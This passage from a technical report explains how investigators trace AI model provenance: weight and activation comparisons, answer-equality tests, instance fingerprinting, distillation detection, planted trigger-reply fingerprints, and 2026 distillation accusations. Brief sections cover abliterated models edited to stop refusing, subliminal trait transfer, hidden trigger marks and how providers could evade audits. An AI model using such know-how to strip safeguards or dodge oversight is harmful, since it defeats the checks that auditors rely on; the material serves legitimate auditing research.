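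The rank of Δ helps distinguish an adapter from full fine-tuning. Suppose a small Δ has the rows (2, 4, −2), (1, 2, −1) and (−3, −6, 3). Every row is a multiple of (1, 2, −1), so the rank is 1. For a weight matrix from an actual model, the investigator uses singular value decomposition, which splits Δ into rank-1 patterns and gives the strength of each. A rank-8 adapter merged into the weights produces eight strong patterns, then a sharp drop to the faint patterns left by rounding. After full fine-tuning, the strengths decline gradually over many more patterns.

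The rank of Δ doesn't show how many adapters the developer used. Two rank-8 adapters added one after the other normally give a Δ of rank 16, the same as a single rank-16 adapter.

### Signs of quantization and merging

People sometimes convert a quantized model back to a 16-bit file, but the rounded values remain. With 4-bit quantization, a block of 128 weights contains at most 16 different values. If every weight in a block is a multiple of 0.1, for example, the step between levels was probably 0.1. Some formats space their levels unevenly, which helps identify the format.

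The spacing can also show the order of the steps. If quantization came last, every weight is exactly on one of the levels. Fine-tuning after quantization moves weights off the levels, though many stay close. To check whether the developer did anything besides quantization, the investigator can quantize the base model with the same software and settings and compare the result with the suspect model. If the two are identical, quantization was the only modification.

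For a merged model, she can estimate how much each parent contributed. Comparing the whole models doesn't help much, because all fine-tunes of the same base are nearly identical. Subtracting the base removes what they share. In this example, the numbers are changes from the base model in thousandths:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fine-tune | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Second fine-tune | 0 | 5 | −1 |
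| Merged model | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Only the first fine-tune changed weight 1, and the merged model has 2.8/4, or 70%, of that change. It has 30% of the second fine-tune's change to weight 2. The change to weight 3 matches these proportions, since 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. With billions of weights, the investigator uses least squares to find the proportions that fit best overall. A large remaining difference suggests a missing parent, further training or a merging method more complicated than averaging. Some developers use different proportions in different layers, so it's worth repeating the calculation for each layer.

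### Reconstructing a base model that nobody released

Sometimes a developer publishes fine-tuned versions of a model but keeps the base private, so an investigator can't subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned ones to see what changed. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024), by Horwitz and colleagues, studies whether several such versions are enough to reconstruct the base. The method requires all of them to have been fine-tuned from the same base using low-rank adapters.

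If W is the missing base matrix and M₁ and M₂ are the changes made by two adapters, the published matrices are W + M₁ and W + M₂. Subtracting the second from the first removes W and leaves M₁ − M₂. This isn't enough to recover M₁ and M₂, because many pairs of low-rank matrices have the same difference.

A third model usually resolves the ambiguity. M₁ contributes to both M₁ − M₂ and M₁ − M₃, so the patterns these differences share should come from M₁. The investigator can then subtract M₁ from the first model to get W. Rounding blurs the patterns, so more models help. This method fails after full fine-tuning because the changes have too high a rank to separate.

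### Reconstructing family trees

A public model may have passed through several rounds of fine-tuning by different people. Another paper by Horwitz and colleagues, *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), reconstructs such histories from the weights of a whole collection of models. The first step uses the distances between the models' weights.

Suppose one developer fine-tunes model A to produce B, moving the weights a distance of 3, and another fine-tunes B to produce C, moving them a distance of 4. With billions of weights, two unrelated changes are nearly at right angles, so the distance from A to C is about √(3² + 4²) = 5. The shortest set of links connecting all three models is A–B and B–C, which matches the true history.

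The distance between two models doesn't show which was derived from the other, so a chain A–B–C could mean that C descends from A through B, that A descends from C through B, or that A and C both descend from B. If the investigator knows that A is the base model, only the first is possible.

When she doesn't know the base, Horwitz and colleagues look for a direction in the weights themselves, using kurtosis. This measures how much of the variation comes from a few extreme values:

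kurtosis = average of ((w − μ) / σ)⁴

Here w is a weight, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the weights in its layer. Four weights of −1 and four of 1 have a kurtosis of 1. Six zeros, a −2 and a 2 have the same mean and standard deviation but a kurtosis of 4.

Horwitz and colleagues argue that learning from large, general datasets requires more varied weights, while specialising in one task requires less variety. Kurtosis should therefore rise during pre-training and fall during ordinary fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned model should have lower kurtosis than its parent. Continued pre-training could reverse this, so an investigator who mistook it for ordinary fine-tuning might identify the child as the parent. Pruning can also raise kurtosis, because it slightly lowers the weights' standard deviation while keeping the extreme values.

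Irreversible changes are better evidence of which model came first. If one model's weights are rounded versions of another's, the rounded model almost certainly came later, since nobody can restore the lost digits from the rounded values.

Missing models cause a different kind of error. Suppose B is missing from the collection and has two children, C and D, each at a distance of 1 from it. C and D are about 1.4 apart, while each is about 3.2 from A. The shortest link is between C and D, so one of them looks like the other's parent even though they are siblings.

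### What activations reveal about the training data

Comparing weights can show that someone fine-tuned a model, but it may not reveal what the training was about. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that differences between the base and fine-tuned models' activations can sometimes reveal the subject, even when both models process unrelated text.

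The method runs the base and fine-tuned models on the same random text and subtracts one model's activations from the other's at the first few tokens. Averaging over many texts removes differences that depend on the particular text. For example, if the differences for three texts are (1.1, 0.4), (0.9, −0.5) and (1.0, 0.1), their average is (1.0, 0.0). Fine-tuning shifted the first number by about the same amount for every text but had no consistent effect on the second.

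To find out what this shift represents, the researchers added it to the model's activations as the model wrote, which exaggerated its effect. The resulting text resembled the fine-tuning data in format and general content. The researchers also gave the differences to an AI agent and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning was about. This agent did significantly better than agents that could only question the model.

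The experiments covered Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, and others had learned to keep a word secret in a guessing game. Still others had become broadly misaligned after training on narrow examples of bad behaviour, or had picked up a trait from data with no obvious connection to it.

The method probably works better on these models than it would on a typical product. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by making baking words more likely everywhere, because training never penalises it for using them in text on other subjects. The researchers suspect this kind of overfitting. When they mixed ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning data, most of the signal disappeared. They warn against treating narrowly trained models as realistic substitutes for models with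 broader fine-tuning, such as chatbots.

The method is therefore most promising for finding a narrow, undisclosed round of training. A weak or unreadable difference doesn't rule one out, since the developer may have mixed in other data.

### Testing whether two sets of answers match

A customer who has only a service's answers can check whether they have the same probabilities as answers from the advertised model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) call this "model equality testing". They collect several answers to each prompt from both the service and a reference copy, then compare them using a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy:

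MMD² = (average similarity of two reference answers) + (average similarity of two service answers) − 2 × (average similarity of a reference and a service answer)

The similarity of two answers is how often they match position by position. If the service runs the same model with the same settings, answers from different sources should be as similar as answers from the same source, so MMD² should be close to zero.

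Suppose the reference model answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while the service answers "yes" 60% and "no" 40%. If identical answers count as 1 and different ones as 0, the average similarity is 0.68 between two reference answers, 0.52 between two service answers, and 0.56 between one of each. MMD² is then 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. To get a p-value, the investigator can pool the answers to each prompt and repeatedly split them into two random groups. If few random splits give an MMD² as high as the original, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

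The test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of changes, including quantization, fine-tuning and watermarking, using an average of ten answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues then tested commercial services that offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven of the 31 services gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's released weights.

Different settings or software could also explain this result, so the 11 providers had not necessarily replaced the model. The test doesn't need a local copy of the model, so it is useful for detecting updates to closed models. For example, a customer can save a set of answers in January and compare them with new ones in June.

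The rank-based uniformity test, which Zhu, Ye and colleagues proposed in 2025, needs only one answer from the service for each prompt. It resembles LINEUP, but uses a local copy of the advertised model and combines the results from many prompts:

1. Send a prompt to the service once and to the local copy many times.
2. Score every answer by how highly the local copy ranks its tokens among the possible next tokens.
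3. Find the place of the service's answer among the local ones.
4. Repeat this with other prompts and check whether the service's answers are spread evenly over the possible places.

With nine local answers per prompt, the service's answer can rank anywhere from first to tenth. Over 100 prompts, a service running the model as advertised should get each rank about ten times. If the service ranks last 25 times, its answers are less typical of the advertised model than they should be. A service using a lower temperature would instead rank near the top too often, because it picks probable tokens more consistently.

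Zhu, Ye and colleagues tested for quantization, harmful fine-tuning, system prompts that remove safeguards, and replacement of the whole model. Their test had more power than earlier ones when the number of requests was limited. It can also use ordinary prompts without repeating them, which makes it harder for a provider to recognise the test and send those requests to the genuine model. The test needs a local copy of the model, so it can't check closed models.

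Occasional substitution is much harder to detect than complete replacement. If a provider sends a fraction q of requests to another model, the difference in probabilities is multiplied by q and MMD² by q². Diverting a tenth of requests would reduce the MMD² of 0.08 in the earlier example to 0.0008, so the investigator would need roughly a hundred times as many answers to detect the substitution.

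### FLIPS: recognising a particular set-up

A regulator who has tested one version of a system may want to know whether another service is running the same version, including its system prompt and settings. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) calls this combination of weights and configuration an instance. Most fingerprints are meant to ignore changes in configuration, but FLIPS is designed to detect them.

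FLIPS asks the model for a random sequence of two words, such as "car" and "sun", and converts the words to 0s and 1s. Language models are poor at producing random sequences. In most of the sequences that Richardeau and colleagues examined, the two words had probabilities within a factor of two of each other at less than a quarter of the positions. At the other positions, the model strongly favoured one word, so its weights and instructions shaped the sequence more than random sampling did.

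The method computes 57 statistics for each sequence, including its length and 31 results from tests normally used to check random-number generators. One statistic might be how often the sequence switches between the words. A fair coin would switch half the time, while one instance might switch 70% of the time and another 60%. A classifier trained on sequences from known instances first predicts the model, then predicts which of that model's known instances produced the sequence.

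The tests used 237 instances of 25 open models, with four temperatures, four system prompts and, for some models, two kinds of quantization. A few instances were "abliterated" copies, whose weights had been edited to stop them refusing requests. FLIPS identified the exact instance 60% of the time with eight requests, 77% with 32, and 83% with 64. LLMmap, retrained for the same task, reached 33%.

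FLIPS rarely confused different base models. Most of its errors were between instances of the same model that differed in their system prompt or quantization:

| Instance | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Temperature 0.4, no system prompt | 98% |
| Temperature 1.0, no system prompt | 72% |
| System prompt meant to make the model more harmful | 86% |
| System prompts giving a conservative or liberal persona | 57% and 55% |
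| 4-bit quantization, temperature 1.0, no system prompt | 87% |
| 8-bit quantization, temperature 1.0, no system prompt | 61% |
| Abliterated copies | 75% |

These figures assume that the instance is already in the database, but an operator can create a new instance at any time by writing a new system prompt. When Richardeau and colleagues left 10% of the instances out of the database, FLIPS recognised 41% of them as new, and it was right only 23% of the time when it flagged an instance as new. In 1,000 checks, 96 of them on new instances, FLIPS would correctly flag about 39 as new, miss 57, and wrongly flag 133 known ones.

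In 91% of the checks on new instances, the closest known instance differed in only one respect, such as the temperature or system prompt. FLIPS could therefore help a regulator recognise a familiar system, but a match isn't enough to show that a safety evaluation still applies, because a small change in the system prompt may have made the system unsafe.

As with LLMPrint, a provider could recognise the test requests and send them to another model. Sending them to a random-number generator wouldn't work well, because the sequences would be too random to have come from a language model.

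### Inferring a system prompt or retrieved documents

An investigator can usually infer more about what a system prompt does than about its wording. If a service always keeps the same persona, avoids one subject or recommends one company's products, the cause may be standing instructions in its system prompt, but fine-tuning can produce the same behaviour. If she has a local copy of the model, she can write a system prompt that might explain the answers and use an equality test to compare the copy's answers with the service's. A match shows that her prompt is enough to produce such answers, but many other prompts might work equally well.

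Retrieval is easier to recognise when the investigator controls a web page that the service reads. She can change a harmless detail on the page, such as a museum's opening hours, then ask the service about it. If the answer changes within minutes, and changes back when she restores the page, retrieval is a much better explanation than fine-tuning. An unchanged answer is inconclusive, since the service may not have fetched the page or may be using a saved copy.

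### Services that pass requests to another company's model

A company can develop its own model and still use a competitor's to answer some customers. In September 2026, the American company Anthropic accused two Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, of doing this with its Claude models. That February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) had accused both companies and MiniMax of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models.

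Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Moonshot silently forwarded requests from users of its Kimi models to Claude and displayed Claude's answers. Over ten days, Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Most of the requests went to Opus, one of Anthropic's more capable models.

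DeepSeek's alleged routing was more selective. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek checked incoming requests for text that identified certain coding tools, such as Claude Code and OpenCode, then sent some of those users' requests to Opus. Anthropic alleges that Xiaomi instead replayed its users' conversations through Claude to produce training data. As far as Anthropic could tell, Xiaomi didn't show those users Claude's answers.

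As evidence, Anthropic cites the contents of the relayed requests. One Kimi user, an engineer building a system for a large state-owned company, had included internal code and working login credentials from several Chinese companies. A DeepSeek user had shared internal documents about a technology company's main AI programme. A laboratory is unlikely to have invented requests like these for training.

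Outsiders can't verify the allegations from these examples, because the report summarises the requests without publishing the logs. Anthropic can see from its own servers which requests reached Claude and what Claude answered, but not what appeared on a Kimi user's screen. The report doesn't explain how Anthropic established that Moonshot displayed Claude's answers. Anthropic also competes with both companies.

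The scale of the routing is uncertain too. Dellinger (2026), in *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims*, describes more than 23 million exchanges from Moonshot and 12.1 million from DeepSeek as user inputs. But Anthropic gives these figures as totals for each company's distillation campaign, and they could include requests that didn't come from users. Even the figure of almost 300,000 relayed requests isn't enough to work out what share of Kimi's answers came from Claude.

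Since both companies have released open-weight models, an outsider could compare the hosted service with a local copy of the same model. The test would have to use the kinds of requests that the company allegedly diverted. If DeepSeek only rerouted users of particular coding tools, a test through its ordinary chat page would miss the rerouting. Comparing the downloaded weights wouldn't reveal it either, because those weights didn't produce the diverted answers.

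Neither company has publicly answered the allegations in detail. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek didn't respond to a request sent outside office hours. Before Anthropic published its September report, China's commerce ministry had rejected American accusations of distillation as groundless.

On September 22, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing unnamed sources, that China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. Stan's *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (2026) says it summoned all seven companies Anthropic had named, then focused on these two and questioned their staff. The regulator had not decided on any penalty. The inquiry concerns whether Chinese users' data reached Anthropic, so it could show that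 the companies forwarded requests without showing whether their customers received Claude's answers.

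## Resemblance without inherited weights

Two models can give similar answers even if neither inherited any weights from the other. They may have learned from the same training data or the same fine-tuning data, or one may have learned from the other's answers. In each case, a test that compares answers can falsely indicate descent.

### Shared training data

Models trained on the same text tend to continue it in the same way. Kuditipudi and colleagues checked how badly this could skew the provenance test of Nikolić and colleagues, which counts matching tokens. They gave Pythia-1.4B and other models passages from the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia, and compared the tokens each model generated next.

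| Model compared with Pythia-1.4B | Derived from it? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General fine-tune | Yes | 82% |
| Pythia-1.4B-deduped, trained separately on the Pile without duplicates | No | 80% |
| Fine-tune on the lamini-docs dataset | Yes | 77% |
| Phi-2, the closest of ten models from other families | No | 65% |

The separately trained model agreed with Pythia-1.4B more often than one of Pythia's two fine-tunes did, so any threshold that identified both fine-tunes would also flag the separately trained model. With the ten other models as controls, the provenance test gave it a p-value of about 0.00001. The model does agree with Pythia-1.4B unusually often, but the cause is the data they were trained on.

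The choice of prompts may exaggerate the problem because most of these models had probably trained on the Pile passages. Nikolić and colleagues used newly written sentences instead.

Constructed prompts can also produce matches between models that don't share inherited weights. In ProFLingo's tests, Mistral-7B-v0.2 gave 70% of the answers expected from Mistral-7B-v0.1, more than any of v0.1's fine-tunes did. Kuditipudi and colleagues count the two Mistral models as independent. If they are right, ProFLingo can rank a company's new model above fine-tunes of its previous one.

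The best protection against mistaking the effects of shared training data for inherited weights is a control model trained separately on the same data as the suspected parent. Pythia has such a control because its developers released two versions. Most developers release neither a second version nor the data, so an outsider usually can't measure how much agreement the data alone would produce.

### Shared fine-tuning data

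Many developers fine-tune their models on the same public collections of conversations. One of the best known is Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. Stanford researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on it, and others later did the same with Pythia. From such data, models with different base models can learn the same layout, the same wording for refusals and the same claims about who made them.

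LLMmap is especially prone to this kind of false alarm because its eight prompts include harmful requests and questions about the model's creator. An investigator who suspects shared fine-tuning data can look for a control model that has a different base but was fine-tuned on the same data. If the control resembles the suspect as closely as the supposed parent does, the shared data is enough to explain the resemblance.

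Alpaca also shows how a developer can learn from another company's model without querying it. Anyone who trains on the Alpaca dataset is training on an OpenAI model's answers. Training on web pages that chatbots helped write has a similar effect, to a lesser extent.

### Why distillation divides the tests

Distillation makes the teacher's answers more probable in the student. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer y, training lowers the student's loss:

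loss = −log p(y | x)

Suppose the teacher answers a question "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time. If the student says "yes" with probability q, its average loss is

−0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q)

This is 0.69 when q is 0.5 and falls to its minimum, 0.50, when q is 0.8. With enough answers, the student therefore learns how often the teacher gives each answer, as well as which one it prefers.

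This formula doesn't include the teacher's weights. The student can have a different number of layers and a different tokenizer, and the order of its hidden units comes from its own random initialization. Weight-based tests should therefore classify the student as independent of the teacher, as they did with Thakur and Khoury's small distilled models. That result is correct under this report's definition of "derived", but it doesn't show whether the developer used the teacher's answers.

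Answer-based tests may flag a distilled student model because it was trained to match its teacher. The student could even copy the unusual mistakes that Stemma tests for. A match in the training-order test doesn't strictly rule out distillation either, because the teacher's answers can carry traces of its own training order into the student's training data.

Checking whether two models resemble each other across many subjects or only a few may help distinguish distillation from fine-tuning. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes a test for both copying and distillation, assumes that the model's owner can write questions suited to the task the student learned. A student that learned only programming from its teacher might resemble it on code but not on recipes, while an ordinary fine-tune should resemble its parent on both. This is only a clue, because fine-tuning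 also changes a model's answers more on some subjects than on others.

### One model's weights and another's answers

A student can start from pretrained weights instead of random ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released six smaller models alongside its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. DeepSeek fine-tuned them on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1.

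These students have a parent from one company and a teacher from another. The table shows what each kind of test should find.

| Pair | What links them | Weight-based test | Answer-based test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Inherited weights | Related | Related, if enough old behaviour remains |
| R1 and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1's answers | Unrelated | May report a match |
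| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B | The same teacher | Unrelated | May report a match |

The Qwen-based student got its weights from Qwen and its reasoning style from R1, so a full account of its origin includes both models. An investigator who compared only answers might conclude that it was a cut-down R1, while comparing only weights would correctly trace it to Qwen but miss R1's influence.

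### Identifying the teacher

In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues tried to identify a student model's teacher from the student's answers. The students had learned to summarise, answer questions or follow instructions. The researchers had a fixed list of possible teachers, which they could only query.

Grammatical patterns worked better than counts of shared runs of words, which proved unreliable. The phrases "a short summary of the main points" and "the final vote on a new law" have only "a" and "the" in common, but both follow the pattern determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun. Students tended to favour the same patterns as their teachers, even though the subject, and so the vocabulary, changed from prompt to prompt.

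The real teacher may not be on the list. A developer may also have used several teachers, in which case there is no single right answer.

Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, instead test one suspected teacher at a time, using "shadow models" that they train themselves:

1. Train some shadow models on the teacher's written reasoning, and others only on reference answers to the same kind of problem.
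2. Measure how well each shadow model predicts the teacher's reasoning.
3. Measure the same for the suspect, and use the shadow models' scores to turn the result into a p-value.

With Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the suspects' base model, the test detected every distilled suspect at a significance level of 0.02. But the comparison was easy because the independent shadow models had not been trained on any reasoning, so the test may partly detect training on written reasoning from any source. A model distilled from a different teacher would be a harder and more realistic control. The method also requires the suspect's token probabilities, and the investigator has to guess which base model and training recipe to imitate.

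Most other methods for detecting distillation avoid these problems by having the teacher's owner mark the answers beforehand, so they don't work on unmarked answers that a rival has already collected.

### Traits that pass only between relatives

A teacher model can pass some traits to a student through text unrelated to those traits. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student on those numbers. The student, which had the same base model as the teacher, named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

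The effect generally vanished when the teacher and student had different base models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which apparently started from the same weights.

A simplified calculation shows why a shared start matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the common starting point by a small change δ. Its outputs then shift by about Jδ, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. A student at the starting point that takes one small step towards those outputs changes its own weights by

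ηJᵀJδ

where η is the size of the step. The dot product of this change with δ is η‖Jδ‖², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, whatever the outputs are about. A student with a different base model has a different J, and the argument fails.

If a student model picks up a hidden trait of its teacher from apparently meaningless data, that is evidence that the two share a base model. But a student with a different base may show no hidden traits and still have learned its teacher's style, methods and mistakes from the visible text.

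### Account records in the 2026 accusations

In 2026, American companies and officials repeatedly accused Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. To prove that distillation explains a model's abilities, an accuser has to show that the developer collected the American models' answers and trained on them, and that the model would have been worse without them. The published evidence is mostly about collection.

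In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to query its Claude models. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. It cited matching IP addresses, payment methods and request metadata, some of which fitted the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other AI companies had seen the same activity.

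Records like these can show who sent the prompts, and the prompts can suggest why. DeepSeek's accounts allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which is useful for training. The case against MiniMax is the most complete, because Anthropic says that it observed the data collection before MiniMax released the model and that the timing matched MiniMax's published plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

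Anthropic's records don't cover what happened to the answers after they left its servers. Their volume is also hard to interpret. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are about a fifth of the number of examples it used for the R1 students. That is enough to matter in fine-tuning but tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used in pre-training. The resellers that supplied access also mixed these requests with those of other customers, so the totals depend on how well Anthropic separated them.

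Some of the alleged use of Claude would be hard to detect in the finished model. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. A model trained that way learns from Claude's scores rather than its sentences, so it might not write like Claude.

Anthropic published no logs and no tests of the accused models, and its announcement includes no response from the three companies.

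On September 8, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory, AA26-251A, that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the advisory lists which American models each company targeted and describes linked accounts, resellers and software for switching between them. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports the allegation that Moonshot used 18 American models. If so, it would be very hard to identify a single teacher from its models' answers.

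The advisory is more specific than Anthropic's announcement but not fully independent of it. It repeats the claim that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and it cites industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts.

SecureWorld describes a campaign that supplied training data for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and targeted Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4, among others. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those four models existed, so their outputs could only have contributed to later versions. The advisory also calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost for V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. For the original V3, that criticism depends on what DeepSeek had collected by the end of 2024, mainly from older models such as the GPT-4 series.

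China's commerce ministry has called American accusations of distillation groundless.

### Official statements and unnamed sources

In July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a narrower accusation about the development of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, writing, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable." According to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier* (2026), he added that Moonshot had built an internal platform to switch between access methods and avoid detection.

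Kratsios described the information but did not publish it, so outsiders could only decide whether to trust him. The later advisory repeated the claim about Fable and K3. Anthropic's September report mentions one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class, which is consistent with that claim. These statements may all draw on the same records.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said days earlier that the government could sanction Chinese developers if proof of copying emerged. When the White House made a more general accusation in an April memo, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

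The October reports about GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in early September, used a different kind of evidence. The Information's *OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs* alleges that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied on Astra's outputs. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes the allegation to people with direct knowledge and identifies the models allegedly trained with Astra as Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017.

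People inside a company can know what it trained on, which a supplier's account records can't show. But readers can't question unnamed sources or judge their motives, and "relied heavily" doesn't specify an amount. A limited version of the claim fits the dates. DeepSeek released its upgrade on October 17, about six weeks after Astra came out. That is enough time to fine-tune an existing model on Astra's answers, but probably not to build a new one around them.

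OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot had not commented on the report by the next day, according to the Thai news site RYT9. OpenAI had already accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on September 30, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. No public technical evidence had verified the October allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026).

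### What style and benchmarks could add

Similar benchmark scores are weak evidence of distillation. K3 matched leading American models on several benchmarks, but a developer with good data and enough computing power could achieve that independently. Shared wrong answers would be stronger evidence if models with no link to the supposed teacher didn't make the same mistakes.

Resemblance outside the model's answers is even weaker evidence. In September the Chinese robotics company JoyIn accused OpenAI of distilling its systems and copying its website's cosmic design for the launch of Astra. A similar website is not evidence about what a model trained on. Wright (2026), in *In the Wild West of AI, Everybody Is Accusing Everybody Else*, calls the distillation accusation the first known one by a Chinese developer against an American one.

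Outsiders could test an open-weight model such as K3 for resemblance to Claude without Moonshot's help. They would need to compare it with models from developers that used similar data and had no known access to Claude. Such models are scarce because Claude's answers already circulate in public datasets and on the web. A strong resemblance would support the accusation that Moonshot collected Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts if it fitted the subjects and dates in Anthropic's account records. On its own, the resemblance wouldn't show whether Moonshot collected the answers through those accounts or downloaded them with the rest of its public training data.

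## Planted marks, leaked identifiers and records

A developer who expects copying can train an identifier into a model before release. Papers often call this a fingerprint, but it is a planted mark, because the model would not otherwise have it. Companies also reveal a model's origin in what they publish or accidentally leave visible, such as a model name in a product's network traffic.

### Teaching a model a secret reply

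Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted the first such marks in models that generate text. They used four steps:

1. Write ten secret prompts, each a random jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names or arbitrary tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT".
2. Choose one reply for all ten. They used the Japanese word for "hedgehog".
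3. Add 50 ordinary instructions with normal answers, so that the model doesn't start producing nonsense elsewhere.
4. Fine-tune the model on these 60 examples and release it.

To test a suspect model, the developer sends the secret prompts and counts how many get the secret reply. Marking the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 took less than a minute on one graphics processor.

The mark can survive fine-tuning because a customer's training data almost never contains the secret prompts, so the training doesn't directly push the model to change its replies to them. Short triggers lack this protection. When Xu and colleagues used the rare token "cf" as the trigger, later fine-tuning completely erased the mark in ten of eleven models.

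Quantization mostly changes answers that were nearly tied, and training puts the secret reply far ahead of the alternatives. Suppose the reply's first token has a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up has 0.005. The gap between their raw scores is ln(0.99 / 0.005), or 5.3. For two ordinary tokens with probabilities of 0.35 and 0.33, the gap is only 0.06, so a much smaller rounding error can swap them.

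The way a developer plants the mark greatly affects how well it survives fine-tuning. With the simple prompts above and access only to answers, ten of the models gave the secret reply to 32% to 44% of the secret prompts after fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues then put the jumble inside a normal-looking conversation and trained the model only on the reply. They tested four models, each fine-tuned on three datasets. In 11 of the 12 cases, the model still gave the secret reply every time, and in the other, 75% of the time.

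With this version, however, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 fine-tuned on one dataset also gave the secret reply to 35.7% of prompts that only resembled the secret ones. Someone who knew the general format of the secret prompts could have found the mark by guessing, then trained the model to stop giving the reply.

Another version survived in all 51 fine-tuned models but requires access to the suspect model's weights. The developer trains the embeddings together with a small adapter, which it keeps private. To test a suspect, the developer puts the suspect's embeddings into its own copy of the model, adds the adapter and sends the prompts. Since everything else comes from the developer's copy, a match is evidence only that the suspect inherited the embeddings.

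### What a planted mark can prove

A planted mark can be strong evidence of descent because an unrelated model is very unlikely to give the planted response, such as answering a random jumble of text with "hedgehog". It can also show the direction of descent, which most similarity measures can't. If one company marks a base model and a second company fine-tunes it and adds its own mark, the fine-tuned model responds to both companies' prompts, while the base model responds only to the first company's.

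A dishonest accuser might find an odd prompt that a rival's model already answers in a peculiar way, then claim to have planted the pair. Chain & Hash, a later kind of mark, makes this harder by using a cryptographic hash to choose each reply. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a version with ten prompts and 256 possible replies, in which a model must give the chosen reply to at least two prompts. An unrelated model that picked evenly among the 256 replies would pass about once in 1,500 tries. An accuser could still try thousands of prompt lists until one passed, so a developer should also deposit a hash of the prompts with a third party before releasing the model.

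A planted mark can't help trace copies of a model released before the mark was added. If a developer releases a model in January and plants a mark in March, everyone who downloaded it in between has an unmarked copy, and any model made from one of those copies will be unmarked too. To trace those models, the developer needs a natural fingerprint or prompts found by search, as in TRAP.

### A different mark for every customer

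A company that supplies the same model to many customers may want to mark each copy differently so it can tell whose copy leaked. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to produce such marks on demand. The network takes a description of a secret prompt and reply, and outputs a low-rank adapter that adds the mark to the model.

Training this network took between 25 and 120 hours on one graphics processor, and each base model needs its own network. After that, a new mark takes a single pass through the network. If training a mark the old way takes about a minute, the new method starts saving time only after very roughly 1,500 marks, or 7,200 in the slowest case.

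In tests on 15 models with up to 7 billion parameters, 96% to 100% of the marks worked. After 8-bit quantization, at least 94% still did. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned ten marked copies of each model, and 146 of the 150 marks survived.

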